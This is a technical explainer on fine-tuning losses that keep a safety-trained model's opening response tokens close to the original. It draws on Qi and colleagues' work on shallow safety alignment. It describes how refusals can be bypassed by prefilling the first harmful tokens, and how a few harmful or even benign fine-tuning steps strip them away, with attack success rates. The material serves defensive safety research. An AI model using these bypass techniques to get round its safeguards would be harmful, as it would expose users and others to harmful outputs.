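# Fine-tuning losses that keep a model's first response tokens close to its safety-trained version

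## Why refusals depend on the opening tokens, and how fine-tuning changes them

A large language model writes text one small piece at a time, and its developers usually train it to refuse harmful requests. Companies and researchers often fine-tune the released model, which means training it further on their own examples, for tasks such as writing database queries or summarising conversations. Fine-tuning can remove the refusals, sometimes even when the examples contain nothing harmful. One group of remedies changes the loss, the quantity that training reduces, so that the model still learns the new task but the probabilities of its first few response words stay close to those of the safety-trained version.

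In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (preprint 2024, conference paper 2025), Qi, Panda and colleagues proposed a loss of this kind. They based their case for it on measurements of where in a response safety training acts and where fine-tuning undoes it. They measured Llama-2 and Gemma, openly released models from Meta and Google, so their figures describe models of that time.

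### Next-token prediction, standard SFT and KL divergence

Language models read and write tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a prompt $x$ and the response tokens so far, $y_{<t}$, a model with weights $\theta$ assigns a probability $\pi_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})$ to every vocabulary item $v$ as the next token. The software draws one token from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole response is therefore a product:

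$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{|y|} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Each token a model generates becomes part of the input for all later tokens, so a response that opens with "I cannot" can continue very differently from one that opens with "Sure, here is", even when the prompt is the same.

Developers first train a model on a large body of text to produce a base model, such as Llama-2-7B, which continues whatever text it receives. Safety training then turns the base model into an aligned model, such as Llama-2-7B-Chat. This training usually combines example answers with methods that reward preferred responses, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

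Most fine-tuning of an aligned model uses standard SFT, short for supervised fine-tuning with the ordinary cross-entropy loss. The trainer supplies pairs of a prompt $x$ and a desired answer $y$, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the average over these pairs of

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Each term in the sum is the loss at one position. The term is about 0.69 if the model gives the training token a probability of 0.5, and about 6.9 if the probability is 0.001. At each step, the algorithm computes the gradient, which is the direction of weight change that raises the loss fastest, and moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction. Training tokens with a low probability under the model tend to produce larger gradients than those with a high probability.

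To compare two models at a given position, researchers use the KL divergence (Kullback–Leibler divergence) between their next-token distributions $P$ and $Q$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_v P(v) \log \frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

The divergence is zero when the distributions are identical and grows as they separate. If one model gives "I" a probability of 0.95 and "Sure" 0.05, and another model reverses these probabilities, the divergence is about 2.65. Swapping $P$ and $Q$ generally changes the value. The divergence also has no sign. As Qi and colleagues point out, a large value can mean that a model has moved either towards safer text or away from it. Someone has to read the answers to find out which.

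### How researchers count harmful answers

Most of the figures in this section come from HEx-PHI, a test set of 330 harmful requests, 30 in each of 11 categories. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, built it from the lists of forbidden uses in Meta's and OpenAI's policies. The model under test answers every request, and GPT-4 scores each answer from 1 to 5 using the company's policy, the request and a rubric. A score of 1 means that the model declined or steered the conversation elsewhere, and a score of 5 means that it fulfilled the request completely.

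The same team also tried a cheaper method, a search for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry", and found that it misclassified both harmful and harmless answers. One fine-tuned model gave working advice on smuggling goods past airport security, and the search counted the answer as safe because it contained the word "illegal". Another model, asked for a scientific-sounding article linking vaccines to autism, wrote one that found no such link. The search flagged the article as harmful because it contained no refusal phrase, while the judge scored it 1.

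Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful test requests for which the judge rates the model's answer harmful. Qi and colleagues use the term only for models under attack and write "harmfulness rate" otherwise, but they calculate both the same way. They count an answer as harmful only if it scores 5, which makes the reported rates conservative. An answer that contains explicitly prohibited content but only partly serves the request can score 4 and go uncounted.

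*Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) also uses HEx-PHI, but with the smaller GPT-4o-mini as judge, and it counts every score of 3 or more as compliance. For the same scores, this threshold gives an equal or higher ASR than a stricter one would. The difference between an ASR of 5% in one paper and 10% in another may therefore come entirely from the choice of judge and threshold, so comparisons within a paper are much safer.

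### Where safety training acts

Aligned models of the Llama-2 generation usually begin their refusals with the same few words. On HEx-PHI, Qi and colleagues found that Llama-2-7B-Chat opened its response with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases, and that Gemma-7b-1.1-IT opened with "I am unable" in 96.7%. Such a stock opening is called a refusal prefix. They then tested how much effect the prefix has by itself, since it could be only a habit of phrasing, with refusal depending on the whole response.

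For this they used the base models, which have had no safety training, placing a refusal prefix at the start of the response and letting the model write the rest. The percentages of harmful answers on HEx-PHI were as follows.

| Opening placed in the response | Llama-2-7B base | Gemma-7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6 | 85.4 |
| "I cannot" | 16.4 | 8.7 |
| "I apologize" | 14.4 | 14.1 |
| "I am unable" | 8.1 | 3.9 |
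| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4 | 2.7 |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1 | 1.0 |

A few words thus brought a model without any safety training close to the aligned versions, which scored 0% (Llama) and 2.1% (Gemma) with no prefix. This happens because the base model has learned from human writing in its training text that "I apologize, but I cannot" seldom precedes a set of instructions. Safety training can therefore make the model appear safe just by making the prefix likely.

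Qi and colleagues tested whether safety training takes this shortcut by comparing aligned and base models on harmful answers. A version of GPT-3.5 Turbo whose safeguards had been removed by fine-tuning wrote a harmful answer to each of the 330 requests. They then fed these answers token by token to the aligned and base models and computed $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{aligned}} \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}})$ at each position. For both Llama and Gemma, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later in the answer, where the aligned model predicted the next token much as the base model did. They named this pattern shallow safety alignment.

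Let $h$ be a harmful answer and $h_1$ its first token. In the extreme case, safety training drives the probability of $h_1$ to zero. The probability of the whole answer is then also zero, because it is the product of the conditional probabilities of its tokens. But the probability of the remaining tokens given $h_1$ could still be 1. Such a model would pass every ordinary test but complete the harmful answer if something else supplied $h_1$.

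Real models come close to this. When Qi and colleagues started Llama-2-7B-Chat's response with the first 5 tokens of a harmful answer, the attack success rate (ASR) was 42.1%. It rose to 51.5% with 10 tokens and 57.0% with 40. This complements the refusal-prefix result, because here a few words can undo the refusals of a model that does have safety training. Even after 40 harmful tokens, though, about 43% of the answers did not receive the top harm score, so the opening tokens account for a large part of the refusal behaviour but probably not all of it.

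### Why safety training stops so early

Qi and colleagues attribute the pattern to how developers collect training signals. People who write example answers do not begin a bomb recipe and then refuse halfway through. In RLHF, rewards are based on responses the model generates itself. Once the model reliably opens with a refusal prefix, it almost never produces a harmful opening, so training almost never penalizes what it would write after one.

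Two years after the preprint, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) gave a more mathematical account in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*. They start from the tendency of a next-token predictor to continue in the direction it has already taken, which they call autoregressive consistency. Suppose that beyond some position the base model gives the next token of a refusal a probability above $1-\epsilon$. The model computes its probabilities from raw scores with the softmax function, and when one token holds nearly all the probability, small changes in the scores barely change the output. In their derivation, the squared norm of the matrix that describes this sensitivity is below $2\epsilon$. If the raw scores respond to the weights with a strength of at most $C$, the chain rule limits the gradient of the late-position probabilities to less than $C\sqrt{2\epsilon}$. The later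 tokens of a refusal therefore contribute little at the start of safety training, and the learning signal comes mainly from the first few. They derive this for both SFT and direct preference optimization, a common way to train on pairs of better and worse responses.

The measurements fit the argument only loosely. On 256 harmful requests, each with one refusal and one harmful response, Lyu and colleagues found that Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B gave the actual next token a sharply higher probability after the initial positions in both kinds of response. But the probability they discuss is around 0.5, far from certainty. With $\epsilon = 0.5$, the bound on the squared norm is 1, which holds for every softmax anyway. They acknowledge that their data support a soft version of the assumption but do not verify the idealised one. The theorem is a plausible explanation for the direction of the effect,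 but the size of the effect has to be measured.

The same reasoning explains why a model readily continues a harmful response once it has begun. The base model becomes more confident in its predictions as a harmful response goes on, just as it does during a refusal. If safety training leaves the predictions for later tokens mostly unchanged, the aligned model keeps them.

### Later models

*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) found a related pattern by a different method. It counts, at each position, the tokens to which the base model gives more probability than the aligned model does. The count fell from 45 at the first three positions to 35 from the sixteenth position on for harmful requests, and from 30 to 25 for ordinary ones. The paper treats the decline as confirmation of shallow alignment, but the decline is gentle, and much of the difference between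 harmful and ordinary requests persists at later positions.

Diffusion language models can fill in the positions of a response in any order. *A2D* (2025) adapts the KL measurement to these models and finds that the divergence between aligned and base models also decays over successive decoding steps. Early concentration is therefore not limited to models that write from left to right, but in diffusion models "early" refers to the order of decoding, and the tokens decoded first may be anywhere in the text.

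Some recent training methods produce a divergence that extends past the opening tokens. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes the safety alignment of current models as shallow, but its model first assesses the conversation and then emits a decision token. The divergence between the trained and untrained versions spreads over the assessment, peaks around the decision token and fades afterwards. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) trains models to reason about safety before they answer, and finds that divergence from the base model stays high throughout responses to safety-related prompts but very low on general ones. As explained above, high divergence alone does not prove that a model is safer. A loss that protects a fixed set of opening positions suits a model whose refusals depend mostly on those positions, but it would protect the wrong part of the response in a model that decides whether to refuse at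 a later token.

### What happens in the first steps of harmful fine-tuning

Harmful fine-tuning is training on data that contain harmful answers or otherwise teach the model to comply with harmful requests. Qi, Zeng and colleagues removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards by fine-tuning it on only 10 examples, for less than 20 US cents. The 2024 preprint examines where in the response this damage occurs.

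Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat by standard SFT on 100 harmful requests with harmful answers, using 64 examples per step and a learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-5}$. At each position in the training answers, they recorded the average loss and the size of its gradient. They also had the fine-tuned model answer the HEx-PHI requests, which were not in its training data. At each position in these answers, they computed $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{aligned}})$, the divergence from a frozen copy of the starting model, called the reference model.

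Loss and gradient were both largest at the first few tokens, as the earlier evidence would suggest. An aligned model that opens nearly every refusal with "I" must give very little probability to the first word of a harmful answer. If that probability were 0.001, the loss there would be ten times the loss on a later token with probability 0.5. (These probabilities are illustrative; the paper plots averages.) The largest gradients in fine-tuning therefore fall on the predictions that safety training had changed most.

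After a few steps the model had drifted far from the reference model at the opening positions and much less at later ones. The ASR followed quickly:

| Gradient steps on 100 harmful examples | ASR on HEx-PHI |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5% |
| 2 | 22.4% |
| 4 | 76.4% |
| 6 | 87.9% |

After six steps of 64 examples, the model had seen each example fewer than four times on average. A full run of 25 passes through the data ended only about one point higher.

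Low divergence at later positions means that the two models make largely similar predictions when given the same preceding text. That text comes from the fine-tuned model's answer. If the answer opens with compliance, the reference model is also given a compliant opening, and in many cases it would continue in the same vein. Divergence at position 50 can therefore be low even if the reference model would never have produced the preceding text itself.

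The curves show that the largest changes are at the opening tokens and that the ASR rises over the same steps, but they don't establish cause by themselves, because other changes in the weights happen at the same time. A more direct test is to run the same attack with the constrained loss of Qi and colleagues, which holds the opening tokens' probabilities near their original values.

### The same pattern in harmless data

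Benign fine-tuning uses ordinary task data with no harmful examples. Qi and colleagues repeated the gradient measurement on two such datasets: SQL Create Context, which pairs plain-language questions with database queries, and Samsum, which pairs dialogues with short summaries. In both, the gradients at the start of training were again much larger at the first few tokens.

Fine-tuning weakened refusals early here as well. Llama-2-7B-Chat's ASR rose from 1.5% to 13.6% after 10 steps on SQL Create Context and to 22.1% after 10 steps on Samsum. Continuing to more than 600 steps added only one to four more points.

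The gradients are large even though neither dataset contains requests the model would refuse. Qi and colleagues attribute this to stock affirmative openings. Instruction training has made the aligned model assign very high probability to openings like "Sure, I'd be happy to help!" when it responds to a normal request. The answers in a task dataset start directly with the query or the summary, so the model gives their first tokens low probability and the loss there is high.

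They hypothesize that large updates meant to remove "Sure" from the start of ordinary answers may overshoot and also disturb the probabilities of "I cannot" at the same positions after harmful requests, which would make the model refuse less often. As evidence, they note that most of the loss of refusals occurs in the steps when the gradients at the opening tokens are largest. In later experiments, they raised the learning rate gradually over the first 10 steps, a technique known as warmup, and standard SFT on the same two datasets removed far fewer refusals.

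Neither observation shows that the affirmative openings are the cause. Warmup makes early updates smaller at every token position, not only in the opening. Qi, Zeng and colleagues, who reported the loss of safety under benign fine-tuning in 2023, suggested two other possible reasons for it. Neural networks generally forget some of their earlier training when they learn something new, and being helpful can conflict with being harmless. The hypothesis about openings is compatible with the first reason, and would mean that the forgetting begins in the opening tokens. Isolating the effect of the openings would require varying them in the training answers while keeping everything else the same.

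### Who chooses the loss

A protective loss has an effect only if whoever runs the training uses it. Qi, Zeng and colleagues describe two kinds of attacker. The first is a customer who uploads a dataset to a company, which trains the model on its own machines and gives the customer access to the result but not the weights. OpenAI's service for GPT-3.5 Turbo worked this way in 2023, and the only setting customers could control was the number of passes through the data. The second has the weights, as anyone who downloads Llama-2 does.

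A company that fine-tunes a model for customers can choose the training loss. Qi and colleagues advise such companies to consider a restrictive loss as an additional layer of defence. A filter that looks for harmful text may miss data that weakens a model's refusals. In the 2023 experiments, 10 examples that taught the model to regard itself as an obedient agent were enough to make it comply with harmful requests, though none contained explicitly toxic content. A loss that slows changes to the opening tokens applies to every example, so it doesn't depend on spotting bad data.

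As of October 2026, OpenAI is closing the fine-tuning service that both papers address. According to its *Deprecations* page, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model could no longer start new training jobs from 7 May 2026. On 2 July, OpenAI extended the restriction to those that had not run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days, and on 6 January 2027 it will stop new jobs for the remaining active customers. Existing fine-tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models. Businesses can still fine-tune Google's Gemini through Vertex AI and Anthropic's Claude through Amazon Bedrock, according to a blog post that the software vendor Tessl published after the May announcement.

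It is unconfirmed whether any of these services trains with a protective loss. The *Deprecations* page gives dates and conditions of access but no information on the loss. OpenAI does seem to test how fine-tuned models refuse, judging by the title of a March 2026 thread on its developer forum about a GPT-4.1 mini fine-tuning job that failed during a "moderation eval" labeled "refusals_v3". Such a test can stop a bad model from reaching customers, but it doesn't preserve the opening probabilities during training.

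When a model's weights are openly released, users control the training code, so the original developer cannot stop anyone from removing the refusals with standard SFT or a loss designed for the purpose. A protective loss is still useful to a developer who downloads the model for an ordinary task and wants to keep its refusals, because benign fine-tuning damages safety by accident.

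## The constrained loss and how it slows change

Qi and colleagues leave the training examples unchanged and alter only how strongly each token affects the model. At every position of a training answer, their loss compares the probability that the model being fine-tuned gives to the training token with the probability that the aligned model gives to it. As the first probability rises relative to the second, the model learns less from that token. The method needs a frozen copy of the aligned model, but not the extra safety examples, harmful-data filters or later weight repairs that other defences rely on.

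Under constrained SFT, change at a position becomes slower and slower but never impossible, because the formula contains no boundary that the model cannot cross. The word "constrained" may suggest one, so "soft_sft", the name of the option that selects this loss in Qi and colleagues' code, is a better description.

### Building the loss

Let $x$ be a prompt and $y$ its training answer. At position $t$, the loss starts from the ratio of the two probabilities:

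$$r_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

The ratio is 1 when both models give the token the same probability, 100 when fine-tuning has made the token a hundred times as likely, and 0.5 when fine-tuning has halved its probability. The corresponding values of $\log r_t$ are 0, 4.6 and −0.69. Both models receive the same preceding text, so the ratio depends only on how their predictions for this token differ.

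Averaging the log-ratio over all possible next tokens, weighted by the fine-tuned model's probabilities, gives the KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{aligned}})$ at a given position. The constrained loss instead uses the log-ratio for only the token that appears there in the training answer.

The loss multiplies the log-ratio by the constraint strength $\beta_t$, a positive constant that the trainer chooses for each position. It then applies the sigmoid function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, which turns the product into a number between 0 and 1. The sigmoid is 0.5 at $z = 0$ and flattens out towards 1 as $z$ grows. With a larger $\beta_t$, it flattens out after a smaller rise in the token's probability. For a token that has become 100 times as likely, the sigmoid is 0.61 at $\beta_t = 0.1$, 0.91 at 0.5 and 0.9999 at 2.

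Taking the negative logarithm, multiplying by $2/\beta_t$ and adding up the positions gives the loss for one training answer:

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \frac{2}{\beta_t} \log \sigma\!\left(\beta_t \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}\right)$$

Training minimises the average of this sum over the dataset, just as standard SFT minimises the average cross-entropy.

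Doubling a token's probability always lowers the cross-entropy loss by 0.69, but it lowers the constrained loss by less the further the probability has already risen above the aligned model's. Suppose the aligned model gave the token a probability of 0.001 and $\beta_t$ is 2. Raising the probability from 0.001 to 0.002 lowers the constrained loss by 0.47, while raising it from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers the loss by less than 0.0001. Increasing the token's probability can lower the constrained loss at a position by at most $(2/\beta_t)\log 2$ from its starting value. At $\beta_t = 2$ this limit is 0.69, whereas cross-entropy can fall by 6.9 for the same token.

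### The gradient weight

The effect on training is easier to see after a change of notation. The softplus function is $S(z) = \log(1+e^z)$, and $-\log\sigma(z)$ equals $S(-z)$. The loss at position $t$ is therefore

$$\frac{2}{\beta_t}\, S(-\beta_t \log r_t) = \frac{2}{\beta_t} \log\left(1 + r_t^{-\beta_t}\right)$$

The derivative of the softplus is the sigmoid. When the chain rule is applied, the $\beta_t$ inside the function cancels the $\beta_t$ in the denominator. The aligned model contributes nothing to the gradient because its weights are frozen. What remains is

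$$-w_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}), \qquad w_t = 2\sigma(-\beta_t \log r_t) = \frac{2}{1 + r_t^{\beta_t}}$$

Without $w_t$, this is the gradient of standard SFT at the same position. Constrained SFT therefore raises the probability of the same tokens, but scales each token's gradient by its own gradient weight, $w_t$.

Suppose the aligned model gives the first token of a harmful answer a probability of 0.001, and fine-tuning has raised it to 0.1, so $r_t = 100$. The table shows the token's weight at the three strengths that Qi and colleagues use at different positions, and how far its probability can rise before the weight falls to one half.

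| $\beta_t$ | $r_t^{\beta_t}$ at $r_t = 100$ | Weight $w_t$ at $r_t = 100$ | Ratio at which $w_t = 0.5$ | Token's probability at that ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.58 | 0.77 | about 59,000 | out of reach |
| 0.5 | 10 | 0.18 | 9 | 0.009 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 0.0002 | 1.7 | 0.0017 |

At the weakest setting, this token's weight never falls to half. Its probability cannot exceed 1, so its ratio cannot exceed 1,000, and at that ratio the weight is still 0.67. At the strongest setting, the weight halves before the token becomes twice as likely as it was. Qi and colleagues describe a threshold that $\beta_t$ controls. The weight declines smoothly, but the ratio at which it reaches half is one way to quantify that threshold.

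Because the weight depends on a ratio, the loss puts little constraint on tokens that were already likely under the aligned model. A token that starts with a probability of 0.5 can at most double, and its weight stays at 0.4 or above even with $\beta_t = 2$. The slowing is greatest when training makes a very unlikely token likely. This can happen with the opening of a harmful answer, but also with a task answer that starts directly with a database query where the aligned model would probably have started with "Sure". The weight doesn't depend on whether the prompt is harmful, so it is the same in both cases if their ratios are the same.

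At the start of training, the model is an exact copy of the aligned model, so every ratio is 1 and $w_t = 2/(1+1) = 1$ at every position, whatever the value of $\beta_t$. The first gradient is therefore identical to that of standard SFT. A few large early steps could damage the refusals before the weights $w_t$ fall, so Qi and colleagues add warmup.

The factor $2/\beta_t$ makes this equal start possible. Qi and colleagues explain in a footnote to the preprint that it keeps the gradient as large as in standard SFT until the weight begins to fall. Without the factor, the weight would start at $\beta_t/2$, which is 1 where $\beta_t$ is 2 and 0.05 where $\beta_t$ is 0.1. The model would then start out learning 20 times as fast at the most tightly constrained positions as at the loosest ones, the opposite of what the constraint is for.

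The weight $w_t$ can also rise above 1, towards its upper limit of 2, if a training token becomes less likely than it was under the aligned model ($r_t < 1$). This could help when the training data include some refusals. If other examples make the first word of a refusal less likely, the loss works to raise its probability again, with up to twice the usual weight.

### How much slower

A simplified calculation shows what these weights mean over a whole run. Assume that each step raises the logarithm of the token's probability by an amount proportional to $w_t$, and measure training time $s$ so that standard SFT raises it by one unit per unit of time. With $u = \log r_t$, the constrained loss gives

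$$\frac{du}{ds} = \frac{2}{1+e^{\beta_t u}}, \qquad s = \frac{u}{2} + \frac{e^{\beta_t u} - 1}{2\beta_t}$$

Standard SFT takes 4.6 units of time to make the token 100 times as likely. Constrained SFT takes 5.2 units at $\beta_t = 0.1$, 11.3 at 0.5 and about 2,500 at 2, which is about 540 times as long as standard SFT. The time grows roughly in proportion to $r_t^{\beta_t}$, so at $\beta_t = 2$ each doubling of the token's probability takes about four times as long as the one before.

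Real training differs from this picture in two ways. All positions share the same network weights, so training on one position can change the others. Qi and colleagues also train with AdamW, an optimizer that divides each update by a running measure of how large recent gradients were. If every gradient shrank by the same factor from the start, AdamW's steps would barely change. The constraint therefore works mainly by shrinking some gradients more than others. Tightly constrained positions contribute less to an update than loosely constrained ones, and later steps are smaller than earlier ones because the running measure still includes the large early gradients. The factor of 540 illustrates the shape of the formula but does not predict training time.

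### Very weak and very strong constraints

Qi and colleagues prove that as $\beta_t$ approaches zero, the loss at position $t$ approaches ordinary cross-entropy plus a constant, which does not affect training. The error for each token is at most $\tfrac{1}{2}\beta_t (\log r_t)^2$, so the approximation is good for small changes in probability and worse for large ones. When the example token's probability rises from 0.001 to 0.1, cross-entropy falls by 4.6 and the constrained loss with $\beta_t = 0.1$ falls by 4.1, so a position with that setting behaves nearly as it would under standard SFT.

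As $\beta_t$ grows without limit, the loss approaches

$$2\max\{\log \pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),\; 0\}$$

This penalty is one-sided. It is zero when the training token is at least as likely under the fine-tuned model as under the aligned model, and it grows as the token's probability falls below that level.

Both results compare values of the loss for a fixed set of model weights, so they don't describe how training proceeds. This limitation matters most at the start of training, when every ratio is exactly 1. The one-sided penalty has a corner at that point and therefore no single slope, while the actual loss has a gradient weight of 1 for any finite $\beta_t$. With $\beta_t = 20$, for example, the first step has full strength, and the weight drops to one half once the token is about 6% more likely than at the start.

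A third theorem connects the strong limit to the method's purpose by showing that the one-sided penalty is zero only if the fine-tuned model has the same next-token distribution as the aligned model. The theorem assumes that every token in the vocabulary has some chance of following each context in the training data. The proof is that if the penalty is zero, no token is less likely than it was under the aligned model, and since both sets of probabilities add up to 1, no token can be more likely either.

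The theorem depends on the condition about the vocabulary, which real datasets do not meet. A vocabulary has tens of thousands of items, while a fine-tuning dataset usually contains each prompt once, with one answer, so exactly one token follows each context. Suppose the aligned model begins its response to a harmful request with "I" (probability 0.95), "Sure" (0.04) or "Step" (0.01), and the only training answer begins with "Step". The penalty is zero for every model that gives "Step" a probability of at least 0.01, including one that gives it a probability of 1. Similar prompts with different opening words might together keep the distribution from shifting, because the network shares its weights across prompts, but the theorem does not cover that case. It is safer to read the result only as Qi and colleagues present it, as support for the intuition that a large $\beta_t$ favours matching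 the aligned model.

### What the loss takes from DPO and KTO

Keeping a model near its starting point is an old idea. RLHF penalizes KL divergence from the starting model, and other methods limit how far a model's internal features can move. Qi and colleagues say their loss is new because its strength varies by token position. They adapted its form from two methods for learning from human preferences.

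For a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$ to the same prompt, Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, write the loss of direct preference optimization (DPO) as

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before this stage of training. The constrained loss looks like this formula with the rejected response removed, applied to single tokens instead of whole responses. The removal has a practical consequence. A DPO-style loss can fall even while the preferred response becomes less likely, as long as the rejected one loses probability faster, and *SLIME* (2026) describes this as a cause of models losing good responses. In constrained SFT, the loss at a position can fall only if the training token there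 becomes more likely.

Constrained SFT was also modelled on Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO), which Ethayarajh and colleagues proposed in the same paper. KTO needs only a label that marks a single response as desirable or undesirable, so it can use data without pairs. It borrows from a psychological theory in which people judge an outcome against a reference point and care less and less about further gains. KTO subtracts a reference point from the response's log-ratio and passes the result through a sigmoid, and $\beta$ sets how quickly the value levels off. Constrained SFT also levels off and needs no pairs, but it uses the logarithm of the sigmoid. A sigmoid flattens in both directions, so KTO learns little from desirable responses that are far above or far below the reference point. Taking the logarithm keeps the slope high on the lower side, which is why $w_t$ rises towards 2 for tokens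 that have lost probability.

### The derivation from reinforcement learning

In an appendix, Qi and colleagues derive the loss from a reinforcement-learning problem in which a model learns to produce high-reward responses while staying close to a reference model. DPO treats a whole response as one decision with one value of $\beta$. To vary $\beta$ by token position, Qi and colleagues needed a problem with a separate decision for each token, which they found in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2023).

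Mudgal and colleagues wanted to steer a language model as it writes, without retraining it. Their reward arrives only when a response is complete. The value $V$ of an unfinished response is the reward it can expect if the reference model writes the rest. At each position they look for the next-token distribution with the best balance between a gain in value and KL divergence from the reference model. They remark that this token-by-token problem is more restrictive than the whole-response problem behind RLHF and DPO. With $\beta_t$ as the price of divergence at position $t$, the best distribution over next tokens $z$ is

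$$\pi^*(z \mid x, y_{<t}) = \frac{1}{Z}\, \pi_{\text{aligned}}(z \mid x, y_{<t})\, e^{V(x,\, y_{<t},\, z)/\beta_t}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. If one token's value exceeds another's by 1, the solution multiplies the odds between them by 1.6 at $\beta_t = 2$ and by about 22,000 at $\beta_t = 0.1$. A high price of divergence keeps the solution close to the aligned model.

The exponent in the theorem of Mudgal and colleagues contains the reference model's value function, but Qi and colleagues print the value function of the optimal policy $\pi^*$ there. Their objective uses the aligned model's value function, so the formula should too. With that correction, each position is a separate problem, so the trainer can set each $\beta_t$ without changing the solution at other positions. The error does not affect the loss, because the value function drops out in the following steps.

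Fine-tuning data contain no rewards and no rejected answers. Qi and colleagues therefore assume that each training token is at least as good as what the aligned model would have produced. To express this, they adapt the Bradley–Terry model, which makes the probability that one option beats another a sigmoid of the difference between their rewards. Here the training token competes against an average draw from the aligned model:

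$$P = \sigma\!\left(V(x, y_{<t}, y_t) - \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \pi_{\text{aligned}}} V(x, y_{<t}, z)\right)$$

Solving the earlier equation for $V$ gives $\beta_t \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{aligned}}) + \beta_t \log Z$. The term with $Z$ is the same for every token and cancels in the subtraction, which leaves

$$P = \sigma\!\left(\beta_t \log \frac{\pi^*(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{aligned}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} + \beta_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{aligned}} \,\|\, \pi^*)\right)$$

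Equation 27 of the preprint has the two models in the divergence in the wrong order, as $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_{\text{aligned}})$, and so does the ICLR version. The average just before it is over tokens drawn from the aligned model, so the aligned model must come first. Qi and colleagues' conclusion still holds, because their next step only needs the divergence to be zero or more, which is true in either order.

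The plus sign, however, is essential. KTO averages over the trained model's own outputs, so its divergence term has a minus sign. If Qi and colleagues had also averaged over $\pi^*$, they would have gotten $-\beta_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_{\text{aligned}})$, and dropping that negative term would have made the expression larger instead of smaller.

Finally, they replace $\pi^*$ with the trained model $\pi_\theta$ in the log-ratio, treat the divergence as a constant and drop it. Because the sigmoid is an increasing function, dropping a positive term can only lower $P$. The logarithm of the remaining sigmoid, divided by $\beta_t$ and summed over positions, is therefore a lower bound on the objective they want to maximise. Multiplying this bound by −2 gives the constrained loss.

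The dropped term would have tightened the constraint. If the divergence were $K$, keeping the term would change the gradient weight to $2/(1 + e^{\beta_t K} r_t^{\beta_t})$. With $K = 1$ and $\beta_t = 2$, training at that position would begin with a weight of 0.24 instead of 1. Nobody can calculate $K$ in practice, because $\pi^*$ is unknown. Replacing $K$ with the trained model's own divergence would need care, because an optimizer that could adjust the term would raise $P$ by moving the model further from the aligned model.

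The derivation lets us interpret $\beta_t$ as the strength of the penalty on divergence at position $t$, but it doesn't show that training ends at $\pi^*$. With a finite reward, $\pi^*$ raises a token's probability by only a limited factor. The constrained loss has no rejected token to balance the preferred one, so it keeps falling as long as the training token becomes more likely. Under this loss, $\beta_t$ determines how quickly the model moves, whereas in the reinforcement-learning problem it determines where the model ends up.

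### What the formula guarantees

Qi and colleagues do not explicitly state the points in this subsection, which follow from the formula. They present the loss as a test of their hypothesis about opening tokens and support it with experiments. They acknowledge that the loss may not be a perfect defence and that attackers may adapt to it.

The gradient weight is always greater than zero. If each context in the data has one continuation, constrained SFT and standard SFT share the same ideal solution, a model that gives every training token a probability of 1, but they differ in how fast each position approaches it. The protection therefore depends on stopping after limited training, and someone who can choose the learning rate or the number of passes through the data has some influence over how much protection remains.

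The loss also never pushes a training token's probability back down. Learning from later positions, where the constraint is looser, can change the shared weights in ways that also make the harmful first word more likely. A direct penalty on the KL divergence would produce an opposing gradient that grows as the models separate. The constrained loss only reduces its own upward push at the first position, so it doesn't undo an increase caused by training on later ones.

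At each position, the loss also depends only on the probability of the training answer's token, not on how the remaining probability is divided among other tokens. In the example above, the aligned model gave "I" 0.95, "Sure" 0.04 and "Step" 0.01, and the training answer began with "Step". If fine-tuning on other examples changes these to 0.49, 0.50 and 0.01, the model opens with "Sure" half the time, and its KL divergence from the aligned model is about 0.94. The ratio for "Step" is still 1, so the loss at this position is the same as before training.

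The loss also compares the two models only in contexts taken from the training data. At position 1, both models predict the token after the prompt, and the refusal's "I" competes directly with the training token. From position 2 onwards, they predict the token after the opening of the training answer. If that answer starts with "Step", the loss never compares how the two models would continue after "I". The constraint at positions 2 to 5 slows change in how the model continues a compliant opening, and any effect on the words of a refusal is indirect.

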